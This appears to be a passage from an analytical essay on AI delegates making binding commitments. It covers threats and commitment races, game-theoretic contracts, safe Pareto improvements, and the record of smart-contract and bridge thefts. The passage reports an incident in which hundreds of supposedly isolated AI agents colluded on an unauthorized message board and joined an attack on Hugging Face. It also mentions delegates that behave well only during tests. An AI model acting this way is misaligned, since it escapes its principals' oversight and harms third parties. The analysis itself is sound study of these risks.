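The teams should test inspection both with large models that act freely and with small, checkable programs that control what the models can do. If inspection worked only with the small programs, delegates could rely on it for payments and similar promises, but would need bonds or an enforcer for other promises. If agents could still cheat with the small programs, through false copies, prior arrangements or second agents, better ways of reading code would not solve the problem.

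## Does the power to commit bring peace or better threats?

Suppose that every inspection works, each delegate can bind itself to any plan, all the others can see that it has done so, and nobody can cheat. A delegate that can bind itself to pay on delivery can also bind itself to wreck a deal unless it gets most of the profit. Perfect commitment therefore ensures that delegates do what they committed to do, but it doesn't determine whether they commit to cooperation or to threats.

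### Dividing ten units

The surveyor and the builder can earn 10 units from a joint project if they agree on how to divide them. In this example, they would settle on 5 each if neither could bind itself. If the surveyor's delegate binds itself to refuse anything less than 9, the builder's delegate can take 1 or get nothing, so it takes 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, provided the other side finds out in time to give way.

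But the builder's delegate can do the same, and if both insist on 9, there is no deal. The table lists the surveyor's payoff first.

| | Builder stays flexible | Builder insists on 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Surveyor stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Surveyor insists on 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria in which one side insists and the other gives way, but each side prefers a different one. If they choose at the same time and neither has an advantage, each insists with the probability p that makes the other indifferent:

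9(1 − p) = 5(1 − p) + p, so p = 0.8.

Both then insist at once 64% of the time, and each gets 1.8 on average, far less than the 5 each would get without the power to commit. Smaller demands do less damage. If the only possible demand were 6, both would insist at once 4% of the time, and each would get 4.8 on average.

A delegate that insists on 9 before the other has acted gets 9. This creates a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself first so that the others must give way. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment.

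Each AI could include an escape clause, demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has already made an incompatible demand. But a rival that can read the clause can make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down, so each AI may decide that it is safer without one.

### Contracts as moves in a game

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, work out what a smart contract adds to a game. They draw the game as a tree in which each fork is one player's choice and each path ends in a payoff for every player. One can predict the result by reasoning backward from the last choices. Players ignore a threat if carrying it out would hurt the threatener, because they can see that the threatener wouldn't do it.

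Before the game starts, a player makes a contract move by deploying a program to act on its behalf. The other players need only consider which of that player's own branches the program rules out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach call this restriction a cut. A cut must leave at least one branch at every fork and treat forks that the player can't tell apart the same way.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an extreme example. The owner of a coin can hand it to a rival or keep it, and the rival can then do nothing or start a nuclear war. Without contracts, the owner keeps the coin because the rival wouldn't start a war over it. But if the rival can first use a contract to commit to war if refused, the owner hands the coin over.

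With several contracts, the order matters because an earlier contract can depend on a later one. The player who goes first can commit to one action if the other player deploys a particular contract, and to a punishment otherwise. This contract only has to check whether the other player has deployed one exact text, not predict what other programs will do. Going first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract.

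The same kind of contract can produce extortion or disarmament, depending on who uses it and when. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with Britain's letters of last resort, in which each new prime minister secretly tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. Britain must then either order retaliation and be attacked, or forbid it and be defenseless. If Britain can commit first, it can promise not to retaliate if its enemies make the same promise, and to attack them otherwise. The enemies comply, and all the submarines can go home.

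A third party can sometimes protect the target of a threat. In another of their games, A threatens B with a move that would leave the next choice to C, who would choose something bad for B. If C's contract comes first, C can commit to choosing something better for B whenever A makes this threat. B would then refuse to give in, and A would lose by carrying out the threat, so A never makes it. If C's contract comes last, A and B have already fixed theirs, so C will do what suits C best and the threat works.

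Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if contracts leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever the order in which the players deploy them. A game that is resilient to contracts from a given number of players is also resilient to contracts from fewer. Checking whether a game is resilient can be very hard. A player with 20 forks of two branches each has up to 3²⁰ possible cuts, about 3.5 billion, and an earlier contract may need a response to each. A fast method exists for games with two players who see every move, but almost certainly no method is fast for all games.

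They compare two published escrow contracts, and only one is resilient. In a design by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the seller publishes the file's fingerprint, both sides add a deposit, and the buyer accepts or disputes the delivery. In a dispute, the contract checks the fingerprint, and the side in the wrong loses its deposit. Suppose the maps cost $100 and are worth $150 to the builder, and each deposit is $20. An honest sale leaves the builder $50 better off.

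The surveyor's delegate can commit to sending a wrong file unless the builder's delegate commits to disputing the right one. The builder gives in, because losing its deposit but keeping the maps leaves it $30 better off, while receiving the wrong file and winning the dispute would only get its money back.

The surveyor earns no more from the attack than from an honest sale, so the attack as described requires a slightly malicious seller. A greedy seller could presumably use the same threat to demand a payment. A deposit above $50 would prevent the attack in this simplified version, but no deposit is large enough in the full version, where a party can also submit garbage.

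The resilient design, by Schwartzbach, sends disputes to an oracle that is right more than half the time. A seller who forced a false dispute could lose it if the oracle erred, so the seller has no reason to try. This protection from threats depends on the oracle acting as a judge, although honest parties never have to use it.

### An auction that earns almost nothing

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) describe how bidders could use contracts against an auctioneer. Suppose two identical items are for sale, each worth 30 to Ada, 50 to Ben and 70 to Cleo. The bidders know each other's values, and winners pay what they bid. Normally Ben and Cleo each bid just over 30, which Ada won't match.

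Now suppose Cleo deploys a contract first. It bids two cents if both of the others commit to bidding one cent, and just over 30 otherwise. If they agree, Cleo is sure to win an item, and Ada and Ben tie for the other, which the auctioneer awards at random. Ada and Ben both prefer this to the ordinary auction.

If Ada goes first, she uses her contract to threaten a bid of just over 50, which is more than an item is worth to her. Cleo would have to pay more than 50 to be sure of an item, and would gain only 20. She enters the lottery instead, even though she would have gained 40 if nobody could commit. The table gives everyone's average gain, ignoring the cents.

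| | Ordinary auction | Cleo commits first | Ada commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Cleo | 40 | 70 | 35 |
| Auctioneer | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 110 | 90 |

The auctioneer loses almost everything in both cases. The total also falls, because a lottery doesn't always give the items to the people who value them most.

The attack requires values that aren't too far apart. Suppose there are n bidders and m items, and the leader guarantees items to k bidders, including itself. Let L be the highest value among those who would normally lose. If the leader's threat is simply to return to the ordinary auction, a bidder with value v prefers the lottery when

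v(m − k)/(n − k) > v − L.

In Cleo's attack, this condition becomes v/2 > v − 30, so the attack works on anyone who values an item at less than 60. The leader can win over bidders with higher values by promising them a free item too. Landis and Schwartzbach show that if bidders' values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions where bidders outnumber items by less than 53%.

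Blockchains are an obvious target because many of them auction the space in each block. On Ethereum, users would still pay a base fee, which the network destroys, but the operators who build blocks would lose nearly all their tips. This result is theoretical. It assumes that bidders can estimate each other's values and don't mind risk, and more cautious bidders would be harder to persuade.

### Bribery and collusion

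The bidders' agreement comes at the expense of the auctioneer, who is not a party to it. The same tools can support other agreements that harm outsiders, such as price-fixing and bribery. A bribe is normally hard to enforce, because the person who takes it may not do the favor and the briber can't sue. A smart contract solves this problem if it can verify the favor, as with a vote on a blockchain.

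Such a bribe may even cost the attacker nothing, as in an example that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described in 2015. Suppose an oracle pays each of 100 voters $10 for voting with the majority and nothing for voting against it. An attacker locks $550 in a contract that pays $11 to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. If the others vote honestly, a voter gets $11 by lying and $10 by telling the truth. If the others lie, a voter gets $10 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. Lying pays more either way, so if voters care only about these payments, the false answer wins and the attacker gets the $550 back.

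Courts refuse to enforce contracts that commit someone to a criminal threat. As Leskelä observes, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up a binding agreement to kill the hostages. A blockchain executes a contract whether or not it contains such a threat. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives ransomware, which typically encrypts the victim's files and demands a payment to restore them, as a familiar case of a program that carries out a threat. Courts therefore serve the public both by enforcing some promises and by refusing to enforce others, and most proposals for replacing them cover only enforcement.

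Delegates might also collude without their principals' permission. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. According to METR's report, about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident is a reason to doubt that agents would use commitment technology only for deals their principals had approved, though it doesn't show what the technology would add, because messages are not binding contracts.

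### Keeping the demands and reducing the damage

Some researchers accept that agents will make incompatible demands, and try to make the resulting conflicts less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total more than 100%, so B triggers the device.

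Each agent could instead submit a renegotiation program. This program makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other agent also has such a program, it proposes that both try to take over without doomsday devices. Suppose using the devices would leave both agents with nothing, while an ordinary struggle would leave each with 30 out of 100 on average. Each agent then gains an average of 30 by renegotiating, without lowering its demand or having to agree on what is fair.

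Another version is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent's designers make it care about something harmless, such as whether anyone simulates clouds, and respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against its real goals. If the harmless threat is slightly easier to carry out, an extortionist will prefer it, and if bargaining then fails, the extortionist simulates clouds instead of doing real harm.

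A fallback may lead agents to take more risks, as insurance does with people. In the division of 10 units, suppose each side gets 1 after a clash, the same as it would have got by giving way. If both still insist on 9 with probability 0.8, their average payoff rises from 1.8 to 2.44. But an agent now loses nothing by insisting. It gets 1 against a rival that insists, as it would by giving way, and 9 instead of 5 against a flexible rival. If both therefore always insist, each gets 1, which is less than the 1.8 they averaged without a fallback.

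DiGiovanni expects agents to accept a fallback only if it doesn't raise the other side's demands, but how to define this is an open question. One possible condition is that an agent must make the same demand it would have made if its partner had refused the fallback. Another is that it must make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its partner would refuse. Two delegates that always insist on 9 because they count on the fallback could satisfy the first condition but not the second.

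*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proves that under certain conditions on players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, meaning an outcome that no alternative improves on for everybody. This protects players against disaster, but in the division game above it guarantees a payoff of only 1.

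DiGiovanni lists several assumptions behind this result that still need work:

- The agents commit independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but the researchers have not checked it fully.
- An agent doesn't expect rivals who reject renegotiation to bargain harder against those who accept it.
- Agents can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to other commitments. This is more than most inspections could establish.

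An early mistake could also rule these solutions out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

### Refusing to look at a threat

Leskelä is optimistic because complicated promises take work to verify, and both sides have to do some of it. A trading partner will do this work because it wants the deal. The target of a threat has no such reason, and can refuse to inspect the code that would prove the threat is real. The threatener could still bind itself, but this would be unwise because it might have to carry out a threat that is harmful to itself and never had a chance of working.

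This argument is weaker for threats that are easy to understand. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, such as the system the Soviet Union apparently built to launch a nuclear strike based on sensor readings alone. A smart contract that destroys a deposit unless a payment arrives is nearly as simple, and its code is public, so the target can't easily convince the threatener that it hasn't read the code. A principal could build a delegate that never reads threats, but that delegate might also miss honest warnings, such as notice of a lawsuit.

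Simple devices are also dangerous for the people who build them. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. The Soviet system had another flaw. Its builders told hardly any outsiders about it, and a threat can't deter people who are unaware of it.

### Conflicts that commitment can't prevent

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks why rational agents would end up with an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. Commitment can remove some of the reasons. Two countries that want the same indivisible holy site could draw lots for it if the loser could commit to accepting the result. Commitment combined with conditional disclosure can also prevent wars that begin because each side hides its strength.

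The power to commit can't remove the danger of incompatible commitments, because agents sometimes have to bind themselves before they know what others will do. Clifton suggests a partial remedy, a series of fallback procedures, each of which begins if the one before it fails.

Commitment also does little to prevent conflict when an agent doesn't regard conflict as a loss. A spiteful agent values harm to its rival, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement but its favorite. Clifton considers the extreme forms unlikely, but milder ones also shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Training that rewards an AI for beating others, instead of for doing well, could produce such preferences.

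Even agents that would benefit from being able to commit may not gain that ability in time. Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors that others can inspect, or they might fear falling behind a rival while they work on such a design.

Clifton also warns that a partial improvement in credibility could make things worse. Suppose a threatener demands 4, and if the target refuses, an automatic device costs the threatener 3 and the target 10. If the target believes the threat with probability b, and gives in only when it does, the threatener expects

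4b − 3(1 − b) = 7b − 3,

so the threat is worth making when b is above 3/7, or about 43%. At 40% credibility there are no threats. At 50% there are threats, and half of them end in destruction, at an average cost to the two sides of 6.5 per threat. At 100% nobody carries out a threat, but every target pays.

### Tests that allow threats

The experiments so far can't show whether the power to commit would do more good than harm. In CoopEval, every player had to sign a contract before it took effect, so no agent could use one to threaten another. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni reports from informal experience that models still reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

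A better experiment would let any agent bind itself without the others' consent and make its commitments conditional on theirs. The agents would play for real money in games about dividing a prize as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in auctions and votes where outsiders could lose. The researchers would vary how long it takes to see another agent's commitment and whether a fallback is available. If fallbacks led agents to demand more, that would be strong evidence against safe Pareto improvements.

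Researchers could also look for evidence on live blockchains by searching for contracts that depend on other people's bids or votes. If such contracts remain rare where the possible profits are large, the attacks are probably harder in practice than in theory. But a successful threat may leave few traces, because the target gives in before the threat is carried out.

The most important result is how often commitments clash. If they clash in a fraction c of the divisions of 10 units, each side gets 5(1 − c) on average, which is 5c less than an equal split. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a binding agreement raises each side's payoff by 1. If clashes occur 4% of the time, one such agreement offsets the average losses from five divisions. At 64%, it takes more than three agreements to offset the average loss from one division, before counting any losses to outsiders.

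## What smart contract and bridge failures show about automated enforcement

The experiments with AI agents mostly used points, but smart contracts have held real money for about a decade. Skilled thieves, some working for North Korea, have attacked them throughout that time. The contracts' record is the best available evidence about software that carries out agreements without waiting for a court.

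The record of smart contract and bridge failures is a good test of whether a program will release assets only in the circumstances its users intended. It is a weaker test of trade between delegates, because most of these contracts lend or exchange digital tokens and never have to check whether a map is accurate. It has no bearing on keeping the peace. No one has run the same deals through both courts and smart contracts, so there is no comparable loss rate for courts.

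### How a bridge works

Many of the largest losses involved bridges. Each blockchain keeps its own records and can't read another's. Suppose Ada has 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and wants to use it in a game that runs on another blockchain.

1. Ada sends the ether to a bridge contract on Ethereum, which locks it.
2. The bridge's operators report the deposit to a second contract on the game's blockchain.
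3. The second contract creates 10 tokens for Ada, each a claim on one locked ether.
4. When Ada, or anyone who has bought the tokens from her, wants the ether back, the second contract destroys the tokens.
5. The operators report this to Ethereum, and the first contract releases the ether.

Unlike an atomic swap, a bridge is an escrow that relies on an oracle's reports. A false report at step 5 releases ether that still backs somebody else's tokens. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) explains that the reports can rest on the operators' signatures, a mathematical proof, or a waiting period in which others can object.

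The failures of bridges and other contracts fall into three kinds:

- **Permissive code.** The contract's own rules allowed the theft, although its designers didn't intend that.
- **Stolen authority.** The attacker took the keys that authorize payments, or tricked or bypassed the people who held them.
- **False report.** The contract worked as designed, but whoever supplied its information vouched for something untrue.

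### Ronin and Nomad

Ronin is the blockchain of Axie Infinity, an online game run by Sky Mavis. Its bridge released money when five of nine validators signed. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, explains how one attacker got five signatures in March 2022. A targeted fraud on a Sky Mavis employee gave the attacker access to the company's systems and its four validators. The fifth signature came from the validator of the Axie DAO, a separate organization that had let Sky Mavis sign for it during heavy traffic in November 2021. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission.

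The attacker took about $620 million, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Crypto Firm Offers Hackers Bounty After Crypto Heist*. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and didn't notice the theft for six days.

The nine validators gave much less protection than nine independent ones would have. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any one validator. If all nine are independent, the chance of compromising at least five is about 0.09%. If one company can sign for five of them, the chance is at least 10%, more than 100 times as high.

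Splitting a key more widely doesn't always prevent theft. Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, divided its key among 150 validators, required 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that a thief still took $12 million with a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found out how the key leaked, but had not published an explanation when White wrote.

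The August 2022 attack on the Nomad bridge required no keys. Nomad's contract was meant to pay only on messages it had already proved genuine. It checked each message by looking up the number stored for it and comparing that number with a list of approved numbers. An unproved message has no stored number, and Ethereum reads an empty entry as zero. gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis* that a routine upgrade put zero on the approved list, so the contract accepted unproved messages.

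According to Halborn, Nomad dates the upgrade to June 21, so the error was publicly visible for almost six weeks. After the first theft, others could steal funds just by copying the transaction and putting in their own address. The bridge lost $190 million in all.

It is unclear whether an audit would have helped. Tong's *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* points out that nobody had audited the flawed code. But CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* argues that an ordinary audit would probably have missed it, because the mistake was in a value supplied during the upgrade.

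### Kelp and Verus

Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents a share in a pool of invested ether. On April 18, 2026, its bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, because of a false report. The bridge relied on a single verifier, a service that watches the other blockchain and signs messages about it. LayerZero Labs ran that verifier, and describes how the attackers deceived it without taking its keys:

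1. In March, they tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious software, which led them to the servers where the verifier got its data.
2. They altered the servers to send false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
3. On the day of the theft, they overloaded an outside data source, which left the verifier with only the altered servers.
4. The verifier signed a report of a transfer that had never happened, and Kelp's contract paid.

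A delegate that behaves well only during tests would defeat an inspection in much the same way as these servers defeated the monitoring tools.

OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, found that Kelp's contracts had "performed exactly as written". LayerZero Labs and Kelp dispute who is responsible for the weak setup. LayerZero reports that Kelp had earlier required two verifiers and reduced the number to one. Kelp replies that LayerZero approved the change, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*. LayerZero now refuses to act as anyone's only verifier.

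A group of people with emergency powers limited the damage by freezing Kelp's contracts about 46 minutes after the theft, which blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026).

The Verus blockchain bridge failed twice. In May 2026, a thief took about $11.6 million. According to the security company Blockaid, cited in *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (Protos, 2026), three of the bridge's checks worked, but the bridge did not check that the payouts matched the original transaction. The attack cost about $10, and Blockaid estimated that ten lines of code would have prevented it.

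The developers patched the flaw, and on July 8 about 1,192 ether of the recovered money went back into the bridge. On July 23, another thief took about $7.5 million. The Block's *New Verus-Ethereum bridge attack drains $7.5 million through flaw used in May* (2026) reports that Blockaid believes the second thief exploited the same class of flaw in the same contract.

CertiK's *Verus Incident Analysis* explains that the July thief sent a trivial sum and inserted false entries into a routine record of the Verus blockchain. Verus's own software ignored those entries, so eleven operators signed the record. The contract on Ethereum interpreted the same data differently, accepted the entries, and paid out millions without checking how much the thief had sent. Rekt News' *VerusCoin*, by anonymous writers, describes the forgery differently but agrees about the missing check. It adds that the May patch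 worked only against the May attack. Nobody had made the contract enforce the general rule that a bridge should never release more than it has received.

### From flawed code to stolen authority

The table lists other large losses since 2022 and some smaller recent ones, valued at the time of theft. The amounts for Wormhole, BNB Chain and Bybit come from Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*, and those for Coldcard, Liquid and Bitget come from iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses*. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) covers Truebit, and CoinTurk's *DeFi protokollerine yönelik 121 saldırıda 2026 yılı kaybı $942 milyona ulaştı* (2026) covers Drift. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) covers Binance, and White's *Hydration exploited for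 $2.23 million* describes the two December cases.

| Target | Date | Loss | Kind of failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormhole | February 2022 | $320 million | Permissive code | Flaw in a bridge contract |
| BNB Chain | October 2022 | $570 million | Permissive code | Flaw in a bridge contract |
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Stolen authority | Attackers compromised a supplier's wallet software |
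| Truebit | January 2026 | $26 million | Permissive code | Arithmetic error let a thief create tokens |
| Drift | April 2026 | $285 million | Stolen authority | Signers unknowingly granted administrator powers |
| Coldcard | Third quarter 2026 | $115 million | Stolen authority | Weak random numbers let thieves reconstruct keys |
| Liquid | Third quarter 2026 | $320 million | Permissive code | Flaw allowed about 4,000 unbacked claims on bitcoin |
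| Bitget | September 2026 | $387 million | Stolen authority | Flaw in an outside security product |
| Binance | October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Stolen authority | Attackers used an engineer's laptop to request withdrawals |
| ApeChain | December 2026 | $9.9 million | Permissive code | Flaw let a thief duplicate a balance |
| Hydration | December 2026 | $2.2 million | False report | Contract accepted a forged price |

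Binance, Bybit and Bitget are exchanges, which hold their customers' assets, and Coldcard is a device for storing keys. Losses involving them are evidence of how thieves get authority to move money, not of how well code enforces agreements.

In 2022, flawed code caused most of the big bridge losses. Protos counts six attacks that year, with combined losses of $1.9 billion, and all but those on Ronin and Harmony exploited contracts. Since then, code flaws have remained common but accounted for a much smaller share of the losses. The data company CoinGecko counted 245 attacks from January 2025 to July 2026, with losses of $3.63 billion. Contract flaws in decentralized applications accounted for $546 million, or 15%, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Lost $3.63B to Exploits Since 2025*. iProUP reports that in the third quarter of 2026, attacks on contracts made up 71 of 107 incidents but only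 19% of the losses.

One large attack can skew a monthly total. Rivas (2026) reports in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* that 34 code exploits cost $21.5 million that month, while 11 wallet compromises cost $207.6 million. But $133 million of the larger figure came from an attack on a French bank's own account. Without that attack, wallet compromises still cost more than three times as much as code exploits.

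### Bargaining with the thief

Many victims recover money by negotiating. The May attacker returned 4,052 ether to Verus and kept 1,350, about $2.8 million, in exchange for a promise of no legal action or further investigation, according to The Block's *Verus bridge exploiter returns 4,052 ETH, retains $2.8 million bounty* (2026). The thief who took $40 million from the exchange GMX in 2025 returned it for a $5 million bounty, according to MEXC News' *Crypto Hack Losses Drop 37% in Q3 2025 as Code Exploits Fall* (2025). Nomad also offered a bounty, and OCCRP reports that it soon recovered more than $32 million from 86 addresses.

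A thief should accept a 25% bounty only if he expects to keep less than 25% of the money otherwise. That depends on the risk that police will arrest him or that companies will freeze the tokens they issued. With no outside enforcer, he could expect to keep nearly everything, and a bounty would have to be almost as large as the theft. The thief who attacked Verus in July never negotiated. About 90 minutes after the attack, he began sending money to a mixing service, which hides where coins came from. Bounties also reward attacks, since future thieves learn from each successful bounty how much they can keep.

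In the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in iProUP, about a third of the lost money was returned or recovered by reversing the theft, operators covered another third, and the rest remained lost. Some reversals happened because operators rewrote a ledger, as Ethereum's operators did after the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund. The recoveries are therefore weak evidence that code can enforce agreements alone.

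### Losses compared with the money at risk

Large losses can still be a small share of the money at risk. CoinTurk reports that 121 attacks on decentralized finance, the lending and trading services that run on smart contracts, cost $942 million in the first half of 2026. The value held in these services fell from about $115 billion in January to just over $70 billion at the end of June. Measured against the midpoint of about $93 billion, users lost about 1% in six months, or about 2% a year. Excluding Drift and Kelp, the annual rate is about 0.8%.

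CoinGecko reported $546 million in losses from contract flaws over 19 months, or about $345 million a year. That is roughly 0.4% of the same $93 billion, although the value held was different in 2025. For a $40 bond in a one-day deal, a loss rate of 2% a year costs about a fifth of a cent, less than the half cent that the locked capital costs.

The risk is very uneven, which the averages don't show. Ten incidents caused more than 72.5% of CoinGecko's total, so most users lose nothing while a few lose almost everything. Insurance could spread this risk, but as attacks increased, cover at the leading crypto insurance services fell from $163.2 million to $130.2 million, about 0.2% of the money at risk in June 2026.

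Some simple contracts have done well. The standard contract for "wrapped" ether, which issues one token for each ether deposited and redeems tokens for ether, has run since December 2017 and held billions of dollars without a known theft. But nine years without a failure in a single contract is weak statistical evidence, since it is consistent at the 95% level with a failure rate as high as 28% a year. Better reasons for confidence are that the code is simple and only a few pages long, and that no one is known to have stolen the funds despite the large reward for doing so.

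A contract's age alone gives less protection. Truebit's contract had been flawed since its launch, almost five years before the theft. It had once held about $140 million, so an earlier theft could have taken five times as much.

### What the loss figures miss

The published figures may make automated enforcement look worse than it is, because thefts make the news and the millions of payments that go through correctly don't. Attackers also choose the richest and most complicated targets, which are unlike a simple escrow for a set of maps. Headline losses can also exceed what thieves keep. BNB Chain's nominal loss was $570 million, but the founder of Binance estimated that only about $100 million left the chain.

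Other omissions make the record look better than it should. Few people put an agreement into code if its terms are hard to program, so the hardest cases are mostly missing from the data. Theft figures also leave out contracts that paid the wrong party because an oracle made a mistake, as in the Polymarket dispute. And people withdraw their money after a failure, which makes later thefts look small. The value held on Verus fell from about $90 million at the start of 2025 to under $5 million in late July 2026, according to Rekt News.

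The share of attacks that hit audited projects doesn't show how well audits work unless we also know what share of all projects had audits. Tong found in 2022 that 15 of the 20 largest hacks then listed involved unaudited code, while CoinGecko found that 147 of its 245 attacks, or 60%, hit audited projects. Neither source gives the share of all projects that had audits, so the difference doesn't mean that audits stopped working. On CoinGecko's figures, an audited project was only a sixth as likely to be attacked as an unaudited one if 90% of projects had audits, but more than twice as likely if 40% had them. CoinGecko does report that only about 11% of the attacks on audited projects used contract flaws that the auditors had been asked to look for, though those attacks caused $396 million in losses.

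### AI on both sides

Several old contracts lost money in December 2025, and Protos reports speculation that thieves were using AI to search forgotten code. Nobody has proved this, but tests make it plausible. That month, Anthropic published results from testing ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, the models together produced working attacks on 207 of them. Two models also examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws, worth $3,694 to an attacker. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476.

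That is barely profitable, since each flaw cost about $1,740 to find and yielded $1,850. But the gain rises with the amount of money in a contract, and better models should make flaws cheaper to find.

EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, compares how well AI models attack and defend smart contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 72% of its assigned attacks, up from 32% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Models did worse at finding every flaw in a codebase and at fixing flaws without breaking anything. Newer models have since outperformed all of these models.

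AI also helps with verification. In *PropertyGPT* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules that a contract should always obey, and a separate program tries to prove that the contract obeys them. The system caught 26 of 37 known flaws and attacks, and found 12 new flaws. For the Verus bridge, such a rule could be as short as "never release more than has arrived."

Whether attackers or developers benefit probably depends on whether someone can still change the code. Before launch, a developer can search for flaws with the same models an attacker would use and fix them. After launch, if nobody can change the contract, any remaining flaw stays there for attackers to find with later models. An upgradeable contract can still be repaired, but an upgrade can also introduce a flaw, as happened with Nomad, and whoever controls the upgrades can steal the money.

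Specialists disagree about how seriously AI coding agents threaten decentralized finance. Protos' *Stake DAO hit by hack as DeFi security confidence hits new low* reports that Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, considers all of it "unsafe" because of "superhuman" coding agents, while others reply that most losses come from stolen keys and bad settings. The loss data so far favor the second view, but they mostly predate the best models.

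Verified code would not have stopped the theft from Binance, and AI may have made it easier. According to a preliminary report described in Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, the attackers used the company's internal AI tool to reach two engineers' devices. A delegate with access to its principal's money could give thieves a similar route. After the Kelp theft, Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argued for modeling whole systems and not only their contracts. Such models could reveal a dangerous dependence on one verifier, but they could not ensure that the verifier's data was true.

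### When the pool is worth more than any bond

The map sale with two deposits locks up $400. If 100,000 such sales use the same escrow contract at once, the contract holds $40 million, and anyone who finds a flaw can take all of it. The thief may be an outsider to all of the sales, with no deposit to lose. The surveyors and builders could lose their deposits even if they all kept their word.

Suppose that looking for a flaw in the contract costs $1 million in time and computing, and succeeds 10% of the time. The search is profitable on average once the contract holds more than $10 million, which takes 25,000 sales. Larger bonds deter the parties from cheating, but they make this problem worse by increasing the amount outsiders could steal.

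Giving each sale its own contract helps only a little if all the contracts use the same code, because a thief can exploit the same flaw in every one. The thief has to empty them one at a time, though, which gives others a chance to react. Using different code for each sale would remove the shared flaw, but someone would have to check each version.

A limit on withdrawals gives people time to stop a theft. If a $40 million pool can pay out only 1% of its value per hour, a thief gets at most $400,000 in the first hour. Somebody then has to notice the theft and stop the payments, and anyone with that power can also stop an honest payment. Sky Mavis adopted a version of this limit after the Ronin theft and planned to require human approval for very large withdrawals.

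### What carries over to delegates

If a clerk types an extra zero into a contract, a court can still enforce the price both sides agreed to. A smart contract pays anyone whose transaction meets its coded conditions, even when those conditions contain a mistake. The flaw in the Nomad bridge's code let copycats take other people's deposits by copying an earlier attacker's transaction and replacing the recipient's address with their own. A flaw in a shared contract can also affect every user within minutes, whereas a mistaken judgment affects one case at a time and can be appealed.

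Courts have limits of their own here, since no judge could make North Korea's hackers return the money from Ronin.

Delegates would probably need a much wider range of contracts than today's traders do, and each new contract can contain new mistakes. In CoopEval, models sometimes wrote contracts that left a reason to defect, even in a game with only two actions. Delegates could avoid much of this risk by using a few short standard contracts, but they would give up flexibility, and a flaw in a popular standard could let a thief steal a great deal.

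Judging by the record so far, automated escrow is good enough for small, short deals on standard terms that a program can check, but not yet safe enough for large pools of funds or unusual agreements unless someone can step in when the code is wrong.

### What would change the verdict

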